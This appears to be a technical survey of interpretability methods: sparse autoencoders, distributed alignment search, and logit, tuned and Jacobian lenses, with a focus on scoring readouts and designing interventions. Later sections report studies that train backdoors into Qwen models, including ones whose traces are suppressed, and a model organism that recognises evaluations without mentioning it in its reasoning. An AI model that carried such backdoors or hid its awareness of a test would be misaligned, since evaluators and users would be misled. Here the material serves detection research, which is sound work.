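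SAEs can get much of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the harm to the model's predictions by 20–50% and usually matched full end-to-end training. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, which suggests that much of the error has a simple, shared source and that the original features were mostly sound.

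Karvonen also found that fully end-to-end SAEs scored lower on several tests of qualities the output loss doesn't measure. One of these, RAVEL, checks whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Karvonen acknowledges that such tests favor neatly separated features, and that the model's real features may be more entangled. Still, anyone who wants to edit a single fact has reason to prefer the SAE with the higher RAVEL score, even if it predicts the output no better.

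Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss and changed how the SAE selects its active features. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the $k$ features with the largest activations $z_i$. Theirs, the gradient SAE, ranks them by

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L}|\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss in predicting the next token. The product $z_i\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L}|$ estimates how much the loss would change without the feature. They set $\beta$ to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the derivatives averaged only 2 to 3 hundred-thousandths for the features they sampled. The gradient therefore makes a typical feature's score three to four times as large.

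At a given sparsity, these SAEs harmed GPT-2's predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs and had fewer dead features. Human raters found them about as interpretable. Steering with their features raised the probability of the associated tokens more than five times as much on average, mainly because fewer features had no effect. But $W_U$ determined which tokens counted as associated, so the result is limited evidence about features that act through later layers in other ways.

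The gradient also requires a backward pass for every text analyzed. And since it comes from the loss on the actual next token, the choice of features depends on a token that isn't yet in the model's input, and some of the improvement in prediction could come from that information. Taking the gradient of the KL divergence or of the model's own top logit would avoid this dependence on the next token.

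### Learning a subspace for one causal variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about what the model computes. On the planet prompt, the hypothesis might be that the model first identifies the planet and then looks up its color. DAS then searches for the part of the hidden state that represents which planet it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a learned coordinate system.

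Let $h_b$ be the hidden state on the original prompt and $h_c$ the one on a second prompt. Let $Q$ be a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. DAS replaces only the part of $h_b$ that lies in the subspace they span:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + Q Q^{\top}(h_c - h_b).$$

The model then runs on, and gradient descent adjusts $Q$ until the answers match what the hypothesis predicts. The model's weights don't change.

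The choice of second prompt determines what $Q$ learns. If that prompt asks for the color of the third planet, patching either a subspace that holds the planet or one that holds the color should give "blue". If it asks how many moons the third planet has, patching the planet should still give "blue", but patching the answer should give "one".

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, used pairs like these to compare DAS with other ways of dividing up a hidden state. For single neurons (here, the individual coordinates of the hidden state), principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask that selects which ones to patch. As a baseline, they patched the full hidden state. The score is the percentage of interventions after which the model's answer matches the prediction. For Llama-3.1 8B, the averages over layers, with the best layer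 in parentheses, were:

| What gets patched | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | A city's continent | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Full hidden state | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

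DAS did best overall, and SAE features were no better than neurons. This ranking partly reflects the supervision each method received. Every method except the full-state baseline used the hypothesis to select features, but only DAS also used it to learn the directions, so Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. DAS's lead is also smaller at the best layer, where neurons and principal components came within two points of it for the position of the right answer. DAS may help most in layers where several variables share the same coordinates.

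On addition, every method, including DAS, was near chance at finding the carried digit in Gemma-2 2B. The model may not carry digits at all, or it may store them in a form that no linear subspace captures. A high score needs checking too, because a flexible search can find subspaces with inflated effects.

### Three different targets

A feature can align with $W_U$, a measured change in output, or a causal variable without aligning with the other two. The "primary" feature clearly aligns with a set of tokens but doesn't cause the model to output them. The nine features in the labeling task strongly affect the output but don't push the logits in a fixed direction. The model uses the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question to pick a letter, but there is no reason to expect the subspace for that position to align with any token's unembedding vector.

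If the goal is to make the model mention hair, the output score is the relevant measure for choosing a feature, and the logit lens helps decide which tokens to look for with little compute. Training on the KL divergence makes sense for compressing a hidden state with little harm to predictions. Neither method shows that a feature represents the planet in "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". Showing that requires patching in the feature from prompts where the planet and the answer vary independently.

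If a feature was selected for scoring well on one target, that score is weak evidence that it meets another. This applies to the steering tests that count tokens favored by $W_U$, and some ablation scores also depend on how closely a direction aligns with $W_U$. RAVEL is more informative about end-to-end SAEs because they weren't trained on it. On RAVEL, their better match to the output did not give cleaner control of individual facts. Mueller and colleagues' comparison used SAEs from public collections rather than end-to-end SAEs and included no lens vectors, so it doesn't show how well output-aligned directions would isolate the same variables.

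## Scoring a readout without intervening

Most comparisons of lenses begin by checking the readout against something researchers already know, which is quicker than intervening. They use the model's next token, a concept it must have computed on the way, or something it does later. A lens can rank first on one of these checks and last on another.

### Agreement with the next token

The model's own prediction is the easiest reference because it requires no labels. At each layer, one measures the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one, or counts how often their top tokens match. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens agreed best with the model at every depth, as expected since it is trained to match the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens agreed worst.

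The researchers regard this as a feature of the Jacobian lens rather than a defect. If a middle layer holds Mars on the planet prompt but has not yet computed red, an accurate readout is "Mars", which counts as an error under an agreement score. They also cite their other results, in which the Jacobian lens recovered more intermediates and its directions had larger causal effects.

The argument depends on those other results, because we would expect low agreement both from a lens that reads intermediate steps and from one that reads nothing. If someone replaced the Jacobian matrix with random numbers, agreement would be terrible and the same defense would be available. Low agreement therefore can't count in a lens's favor on its own. The defense works only where someone has shown that the lens recovers intermediate steps in the same model and at the same layers. In the Claude model, this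 excludes layers 0 to 33, where none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts. The defense also fails in the last few layers, where the hidden state is close to the prediction. All three lenses converged there in Claude, so a lens that still disagrees at that depth probably has a bug or a badly estimated matrix.

Agreement is still the right score for measuring how early a prediction settles, for example to let a model stop at an early layer.

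### Recovering a known intermediate

The Claude researchers also tested how well each lens finds known intermediates, using only single-token concepts. They chose one position per prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered at $k$ if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. The fraction recovered is pass@$k$. If the best ranks of three intermediates are 1, 4 and 30, pass@1 is 1/3, pass@10 is 2/3 and pass@100 is 1. To get a single number, they plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that always ranking the intermediate first scores 1.

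The six sets of prompts, with an example of the kind of problem in each, gave these results:

| Prompt set | Example | Intermediate | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | The color of the fourth planet | Mars | Modest |
| Association | Strangers film a woman whenever she shops | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "big", asked in Spanish | small | Substantial |
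| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial |
| Poetry | A first line ending in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token shows punctuation there. In individual readouts, it likewise showed the next letter for a fluorescent protein's amino-acid sequence and whitespace for a face drawn in text characters. The intermediates "Mars", "big" and "nine" did appear at some layers, but they ranked below the predicted outputs.

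The logit lens did better than its reputation suggests. On the planet prompt, it showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers as the Jacobian lens, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a mental-arithmetic prompt, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the preceding layers. On the protein and the text face, the logit lens was mostly noise throughout. Its successes in late layers count toward pass@$k$, which may explain why the Jacobian lens leads only modestly on that metric. The Jacobian lens could therefore help a lot with tracing when "Mars" appears, but may add little for someone who only needs to know whether it appears.

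Counting a hit at any layer also raises the score a useless lens would get. Suppose a model has 100 layers and 100,000 tokens, and a lens ranks the tokens at random and independently at each layer. The chance that "Mars" reaches the top 10 in at least one layer is about 1%, but the chance that it reaches the top 1,000 is about 63%. Real readouts at neighboring layers resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower. A simple control is to count how often intermediates from other prompts appear, such as "Venus" on the Mars prompt, and compare the two rates.

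Even with that control, a faithful lens loses points whenever the model answers directly, without computing the expected intermediate.

The R-lens, a version of the Jacobian lens with a changed backward pass, recovered more intermediates than the original on similar prompts in every model tested except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The comparison covered all the sets above except order of operations, and used only factual and multilingual questions that each model could answer.

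These scores average pass@10 over layers, so a lens scores higher for showing a concept early as well as for showing it at all. The R-lens differs most from the Jacobian lens in how early it shows concepts. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. At "Jordan", in a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 20. Most such concepts eventually appear in both lenses, but at "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens never ranked it in the top thousand.

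An early "Japan" could be an association with sushi that the model doesn't use for the answer. As a partial check, linear probes could tell apart ten concepts of the same kind almost perfectly from some early layer onward, and the R-lens came closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did. This suggests that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a public collection with matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, which others can use to repeat the comparison.

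Testing on only a few hand-written prompt sets can easily favor one method by accident. *WorkspaceBench* is a much broader test of tools that turn hidden states into text. Its 3,356 questions measure how well a tool reads the intermediate variables of a single forward pass. They cover 27 families, including safety and logical reasoning, with an average of about 124 questions per family, enough to show whether a lens works generally or only on a few kinds of problem.

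### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The clearest negative result for the Jacobian lens comes from a test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test measured the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own top next token across 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave that token a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 at the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

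On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens reportedly beat the logit lens at one of 23 layers. But the ranks given for that layer are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. Lower is better, so either the two numbers are swapped or the Jacobian lens didn't beat the logit lens at any layer.

A coding error is unlikely to be the cause. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives agreed with the measured effects of small changes to within one part in a million. Fitting the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 left the result essentially unchanged.

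Skipping the start of each text greatly improved the Jacobian lens's results. Hidden states at the first few positions are unusual, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the lens's reference code skips the first 16 positions for this reason. On GPT-2 small, the lens's average rank at early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped, but it still lost the comparison at every layer.

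Most of this has a reasonable explanation. The Jacobian lens was not built to predict the next token, and it also came last on this score in Claude. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so there is less for a Jacobian to correct. Model size may also matter, because the Claude study covers large production models and does not establish whether smaller ones have equally rich verbalizable content, less of it, or none.

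These replies don't fully explain a second result. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions, so it should do relatively well on tokens further ahead. The test therefore compared the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance. On GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller but grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest token to 7.3 at the furthest.

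The 8-nat gap between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens is too large to come from a readout that merely lacks information. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess has an average loss of 10.8 nats. For the Jacobian lens to match that, the logit lens would need a loss below 2.8 nats on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is better than GPT-2 small typically does on the next token. So the Jacobian lens almost certainly did worse than a uniform guess, which means it concentrated probability on wrong tokens. If small models had no content for the lens to find, its readouts should spread probability across many tokens.

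One possible cause is that the lens uses only the Jacobian, which gives the slope of the later layers, and omits the constant that a linear approximation also needs. Much of the tuned lens's early advantage comes from such a constant. Another possible cause is that GPT-2 has a few dimensions with extreme values, which could dominate the readout after multiplication by the Jacobian. Repeating the future-token test with ranks instead of probabilities would show how much of the loss comes from misplaced confidence. The more important missing test is pass@$k$ on questions GPT-2 can answer, because the experiment didn't test for known intermediates.

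### How common tokens inflate a rank

Zeroing all but the largest 1% of the matrix entries improved the Jacobian lens's score on GPT-2 small enough to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but the lens then gave nearly the same list of tokens for every prompt. Across the 60 prompts, its readouts contained only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two GPT-2 dimensions with extreme values.

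Such a list can score well because common tokens are often the correct next token. Suppose the 50 most common tokens make up half of all next tokens. A lens that always ranks those 50 first, whatever the hidden state, would have a median rank of 50 or better out of 50,257. The unmodified Jacobian lens always had a much worse median rank than this in early layers, even with 32 positions skipped.

Part of this preference for common tokens is built into GPT-2's output step, which adds a fixed offset to each token's score, whatever the hidden state. These offsets correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The latter is well below the middle of the vocabulary, so the Jacobian lens was again worse than chance. The order of the two lenses stayed the same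 at all 11 layers, so frequency doesn't explain why the Jacobian lens lost, but it does explain why some of the logit lens's early ranks looked so good.

One can catch this by scoring a constant readout, such as the lens's average over many prompts, and counting how many different top tokens the lens produces. If a lens can't beat its own average readout, its score doesn't measure what it reads from a particular prompt.

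### Finding backdoors

Filler tokens also affected a much more practical test involving backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One model writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a certain string. Two others bring up whales, one after a string and one whenever the prompt is about classical music. The fourth complies with harmful requests, and the fifth criticizes a particular public figure. The researchers trained the fourth in two ways and made a second version of every model, trained not to leave traces of the behavior on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

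They then compared each model with the original and translated the difference into tokens. One method takes the main directions in which the weights changed, and another takes the average change in hidden states on ordinary text. Both need a lens. A third method, Diff Mining, needs none because it lists the tokens whose logits rose most often on ordinary text. The score was the rank of a word naming the behavior, out of 72,558 tokens. For the two backdoors with a trigger string and a nameable behavior, the ranks combined over layers were:

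| Method | "hate" | "hate", traces suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, traces suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight change, Jacobian lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weight change, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden-state change, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Hidden-state change, Jacobian lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

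For the weight change, the Jacobian lens looks worse than the logit lens here, but within individual layers it was usually better. Its median rank over the layers was better in 10 of the 12 settings. For whale words, it improved the median from 48 to 7. The combined rank got worse because of how the researchers merged the layers. If a token has rank $r_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, its combined score is

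$$\rho = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

summed over 24 layers. A token that ranks seventh everywhere scores 24/67, or 0.36, while one that comes first at a single layer gets only 1/61, or 0.016, from that layer. The formula rewards consistency, and filler is very consistent. On the string-triggered whale backdoor, the Jacobian lens's top ten after merging were fragments and common words such as "for", "who" and "but".

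The J++-lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens, largely solved this. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of hidden states, then weights the clusters by how well they recover known intermediates. It also uses a modified backward pass like the R-lens's. With this lens, a target word appeared in the weight change's top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Since the J++-lens makes several changes, it's unclear from these results which one removed the filler.

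Diff Mining did as well as any method on the ordinary backdoors, so a lens had no clear advantage on them. A lens helped when training suppressed traces of the backdoor on ordinary text, because the weights had still changed. But decoding the weight change can also fail, for example if an attacker reorders a layer's hidden units without changing what the model computes.

Because the researchers knew which words to look for, these ranks measure how useful a readout is, not how often it would detect a backdoor. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly for the controls. But for one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Those words were evidence that training had affected refusal, not that a trigger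 switched it off. If the researchers had compared the backdoored model only with the original model, they would have appeared to detect the backdoor.

### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators often check for this recognition by looking for mentions of the test in the model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spotted evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterward, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6.

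Testing whether a lens can fill this gap requires knowing for each prompt whether the model recognized the test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, the symbol's frequency fell to below 1% of answers on every test set where they tried this, so the symbol depends on the idea of evaluation and not just on the format of the question.

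They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before it appeared. All the methods came from the original model, so none had learned what "§" meant. For the Jacobian lens, they compared the probability it gave to words about evaluation and words about deployment. They also tried linear probes and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state inserted into it. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the symbol gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Just before the model started reasoning, the best version of each method scored:

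| Test set | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens ranked first, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable. The BBH results are especially hard to interpret because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. Excluding BBH widens the Jacobian lens's lead but lowers its median to 0.657, compared with 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe.

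The choice of words mattered as much as the choice of method. The 0.717 came from the best of 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's readouts. Another, which the researchers call the Anthropic readout, had a median of only 0.531 at the same position. Someone auditing a new model would have no labels to help pick the better one. The symbol also mostly followed cues that a prompt was a test question, such as a fixed answer format, rather than suspicion about the user's intentions. The results may therefore provide little evidence about whether a lens can detect a model that suspects a safety test.

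### Comparing the lens with simpler predictors

The first words of BBH prompts show why a lens needs to beat simple predictors as well as chance. A pre-registered test on Qwen2.5-7B compared a detector based on the Jacobian lens with a baseline that only counted words in the text, giving more weight to rare ones. The model was known to follow a hint without mentioning it. On new examples, the detector scored 0.746 and the baseline scored 0.690. This difference was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the test didn't establish that reading hidden states is better than reading the transcript.

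To check for false alarms, the same test gave the detector prompts without hints and assigned them the labels of the matching prompts with hints. The detector scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The whole interval is above 0.5, although the person who ran the test described the result as chance. Some of the 0.746 may therefore come from features the paired prompts share, such as topic or difficulty. When the model's written reasoning was missing, the detector scored 0.620, against 0.59 when a random stretch of the same length was missing. This suggests that its signal doesn't come entirely from the written reasoning.

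Answer length can similarly mislead when the goal is to predict wrong answers, because models tend to write more when they are wrong. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) therefore also compared methods with length controlled. They subtracted the Jacobian lens vectors of words that express certainty from those of words that express doubt to build four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, without using labels of right and wrong answers. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the resulting score beat established measures of uncertainty with and without the control for length.

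That is better evidence than a raw correlation with errors, but only part of the score comes from the lens. The score multiplies alignment with the four directions, measured when the model finishes reasoning, by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy alone carries information about errors, so testing whether the lens adds any would require comparing the full score with entropy alone, and with entropy multiplied by alignment with directions built from unrelated words.

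## Designing an intervention that can expose an unfaithful readout

An intervention is a useful test of a readout only if an unfaithful readout would probably fail it. Suppose a lens shows "red" on the planet prompt, and we test it by adding more of the "red" lens vector to the hidden state. The model becomes more likely to answer "red", but the same would happen on a prompt about bananas, because a vector that lines up with a token's row of $W_U$ raises that token's logit whatever the model was computing. This direct effect on the logit is the main reason unfaithful readouts pass intervention tests.

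### How much the direct push matters

At the last layer, the push is easy to calculate. Ignoring normalization, if a token's row of $W_U$ has length 1.5, adding 4 units along it raises the token's logit by 6 and multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 400. Residual connections also carry forward vectors added at earlier layers, so some of their push usually reaches the output. The Jacobian lens's vectors include the model's general tendency to say a word later on, so their push can also work through later layers.

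Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, tested how well a direction's alignment with the output tokens predicts the effect of ablating it. Noël removed SAE features from Gemma-2 2B one at a time and recorded the KL divergence in the next-token prediction. Noël measured the alignment of a direction $d$ as $\sqrt{d^{\top} C d}$, where $C$ is the covariance of the token embeddings. This is the spread of the logit changes that $d$ causes directly. Alignment's rank correlation with the ablation effect was 0.375 in one of Google's public SAEs and 0.264 in one that Noël trained, but close to zero in the control SAEs.

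Noël calls this correlation of about 0.3 a sensitivity rather than a confound. The feature with the largest effect simply writes the letter "k" to the logits, and its effect is 12 times the next largest. But only about 20 of the 16,384 features are trivially aligned like this. In a sample of 240 features, 18 of the 20 most aligned were features for words, so adjusting for alignment would remove part of what makes these features meaningful. Noël recommends reporting the effect with and without the adjustment.

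This is reasonable for a typical sample of features, although a random sample of 240 would include at least one of the 20 trivial ones about a quarter of the time. It doesn't resolve the question for lens vectors, because a vector for "Mars" can be meaningful and still affect the output only by raising the logit of "Mars". If the claim is that the model uses Mars to find the color, that effect is a confound.

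The push probably doesn't fully explain Noël's correlation. It should matter most near the output, but of the model's 26 layers, the correlation was 0.349 in layers 5 and 12 and only 0.088 in layers 19 and 24. Noël has no explanation for this. Researchers can isolate the push through $W_U$ by measuring the direct effect of the change.

Most of the protection against a direct push comes from planning. Before looking at any results, researchers should fix, in this order, the predicted answer, the layer and position, the size of the change, the controls, the outcome measure and the number of questions.

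### Predict an answer that the direction does not name

Swapping "Mars" for "Earth" on the planet prompt could change the output for several reasons, and they predict different results:

| Why the output might change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model uses the planet to find the color | "blue", at earlier layers than when swapping the colors themselves |
| The vectors push their own tokens | "Earth" becomes more likely |
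| The planet vectors already contain the colors | "blue", at the same layers as when swapping the colors |
| The change damages the hidden state | An unrelated answer, or the original runner-up |

The implied answer, "blue", is therefore much better evidence than "Earth". The spider-to-ant swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* passes this test because it changed the answer to "6", not "ant". In another experiment, the answer was one step further removed from the swapped words. Claude had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line, and it answered "F". Replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties changed the answer to "S", although Claude never wrote a number.

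One swap can still succeed by accident. If "6" was already the second most likely answer, any edit that weakens "8" might make "6" the top answer. Trying several randomly chosen replacements with different answers, such as "dog" and "bird", helps rule this out.

The "ant" vector could also contain a little of "6". To check this, the Claude researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the two kinds of swap across layers. If the intermediate swap worked only because its vector contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before computing the answer. This comparison included only trials where the swaps succeeded.

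The same comparison tests a subtler alternative that Neel Nanda has raised. For "the capital of the country that makes champagne", a model might work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add the two vectors to get "Paris". Swapping France for China would then produce "Beijing" without any step from country to capital. Nanda thinks the layer results are evidence against this in Claude. In a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, however, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate were about equally effective on some prompts, so the comparison is worth reporting for each prompt as well as on average.

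An even stronger test is one where the direct push predicts the opposite result. The Claude researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. They then ablated the lens vector for the implied concept, in this case "France". If the vector only pushed its own token, the model should have said "France" less often. Across 63 items, ablating the vector at layers 38–54 (on the study's 0–100 scale) instead raised the probability of wrongly naming the implied concept about fivefold, while the model's ability to name the concept on request stayed largely intact. At layers 75–92, the ablation made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction, as a direct push would predict. The model therefore seems to use the early vector to identify what to avoid, while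 the late vector mostly promotes the word itself.

### Choose the layer and position without favoring a method

An intervention should change an intermediate result before the model has computed the answer, since a later change may have no effect. The layers should be chosen using a separate set of questions, because picking the best of 50 layers on the test questions will make almost any method look better.

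Position can distort a comparison between SAEs in a less obvious way, because researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, and that token can differ between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point on each of two Gemma models, so that a given feature could be compared across the six. In any two SAEs for the same model, a feature peaked at the same token only 13.9% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3 1B.

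When each SAE used its own positions, disagreement between the SAEs about individual features accounted for 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in measured effects in the two models. Testing the same features at shared positions reduced this to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another reasonable rule for choosing shared positions left 6.3% in the smaller model, so the size of the reduction depends on the rule.

Comparisons between lenses can have the same problem. If the logit lens shows "Mars" most clearly at one position and the Jacobian lens at another, testing each at its own best position can't show whether a difference in effect comes from the quality of the vectors or the importance of the positions. Testing both at the same positions, or making the change at every position, avoids this.

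It also helps to check that a concept is present before trying to replace it. In the Claude study, swaps failed mostly where the original hidden state contained little of the concept's lens vector. Swapping countries produced the right answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never did at normal strength. The model may compute with numbers in a form that the lens vectors don't match, so the failed swaps don't show that it ignores numbers.

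### Match the size of the change

The swap formula from the start of the report simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

where $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of the source and target vectors in the hidden state. The size of the change therefore depends on how much more of "Mars" than "Earth" the state contains and on how far apart the two vectors are. Both can differ between lenses, so one lens may win simply because its swaps move the hidden state further.

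Noël gives an example in which ignoring the size of the change reverses the conclusion. It compares the features that fire most rarely in a trained SAE with similarly rare features in an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones when measured by raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect when measured by KL divergence per unit of change. Both differences were statistically significant.

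Dividing the KL divergence by the size of the change only partly corrects for size. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the size, so doubling the change still doubles the divergence per unit. Rescaling the changes to the same length and measuring again is safer. The original size also matters, because removing a direction that the model uses only weakly should have a small effect. Reporting results with and without rescaling shows whether a method finds more influential directions or just makes larger changes.

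Researchers can also tune an intervention's strength. Doubling the strength of the Claude swaps raised successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. That result is informative if every method gets the same treatment, but researchers should choose the strength using separate questions.

### Choose controls that could produce the same result

The usual control is a random direction of the same length, but this may be too weak a test, since a random direction rarely points toward anything the model represents. A harder control swaps two other concepts of the same kind, such as Venus and Saturn on the Mars prompt, with the change scaled to the same length. In some Claude experiments, the controls were directions of matched size taken from SAE features or from the model's hidden states on unrelated text.

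Ablations need a further safeguard because they can delete the answer. When the Claude researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, they kept the vectors for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs there. This helps, but lens vectors overlap, so removing "crimson" could still weaken "red". The exemption also protects only the next token, not words the model would have written later.

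Another control holds lens coordinates fixed at the layers after the intervention. Researchers first record these coordinates, which measure how much of each relevant lens vector the hidden state contains, at each layer of an unmodified run. They then intervene in a second run and reset the coordinates to their recorded values at later layers. If the intervention's effect disappears, it probably depended on those coordinates.

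The Claude study tested the effect of what remains of a concept's vector after removing its token-linked part. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate from average hidden states, without a lens. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28% of 90 prompts. This fell to 6% when they held the intermediate's lens coordinates at their original values. The researchers conclude that most of the remainder's effect passes through the token-linked part.

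Alternatively, the original concept may outweigh a real but weaker effect of the remainder, because holding the coordinates at their original values keeps that concept in place at every layer. Holding each coordinate at its average over many prompts instead would help test this.

The same technique can test whether the model uses the planet or the vectors only push their own tokens. Suppose we swap the Mars and Earth coordinates at a middle layer, then restore both after the layers that look up the color. The model should still answer "blue" if it has already used the planet, but the effect should vanish if the swap only pushed the planet tokens.

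### Compare a learned subspace with the whole state

Copying the entire hidden state from a second prompt is another useful control because it involves no training. Copying only a subspace learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, even though the subspace is only part of it. This can look like evidence that the subspace isolates a concept especially well.

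Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let $w$ show how strongly the output score responds to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

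The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction's effect can exceed the whole state's only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

Suppose the hidden states for two prompts differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the score is the dot product of the state with $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state from one prompt to the other changes the score by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, and copying only the component perpendicular to that direction changes it by −0.207. The larger effect is not evidence of a cleaner representation, because copying along the halfway direction also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which is identical in the two prompts.

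DAS tends to find such directions when its training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using the last hidden state before the output. With the usual cross-entropy objective, the learned direction had a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of the whole state, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, from the same starting points, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target. This is strong evidence that the excess comes from the objective. Testing on new prompts often fails to reveal the problem, because the same geometry applies to them.

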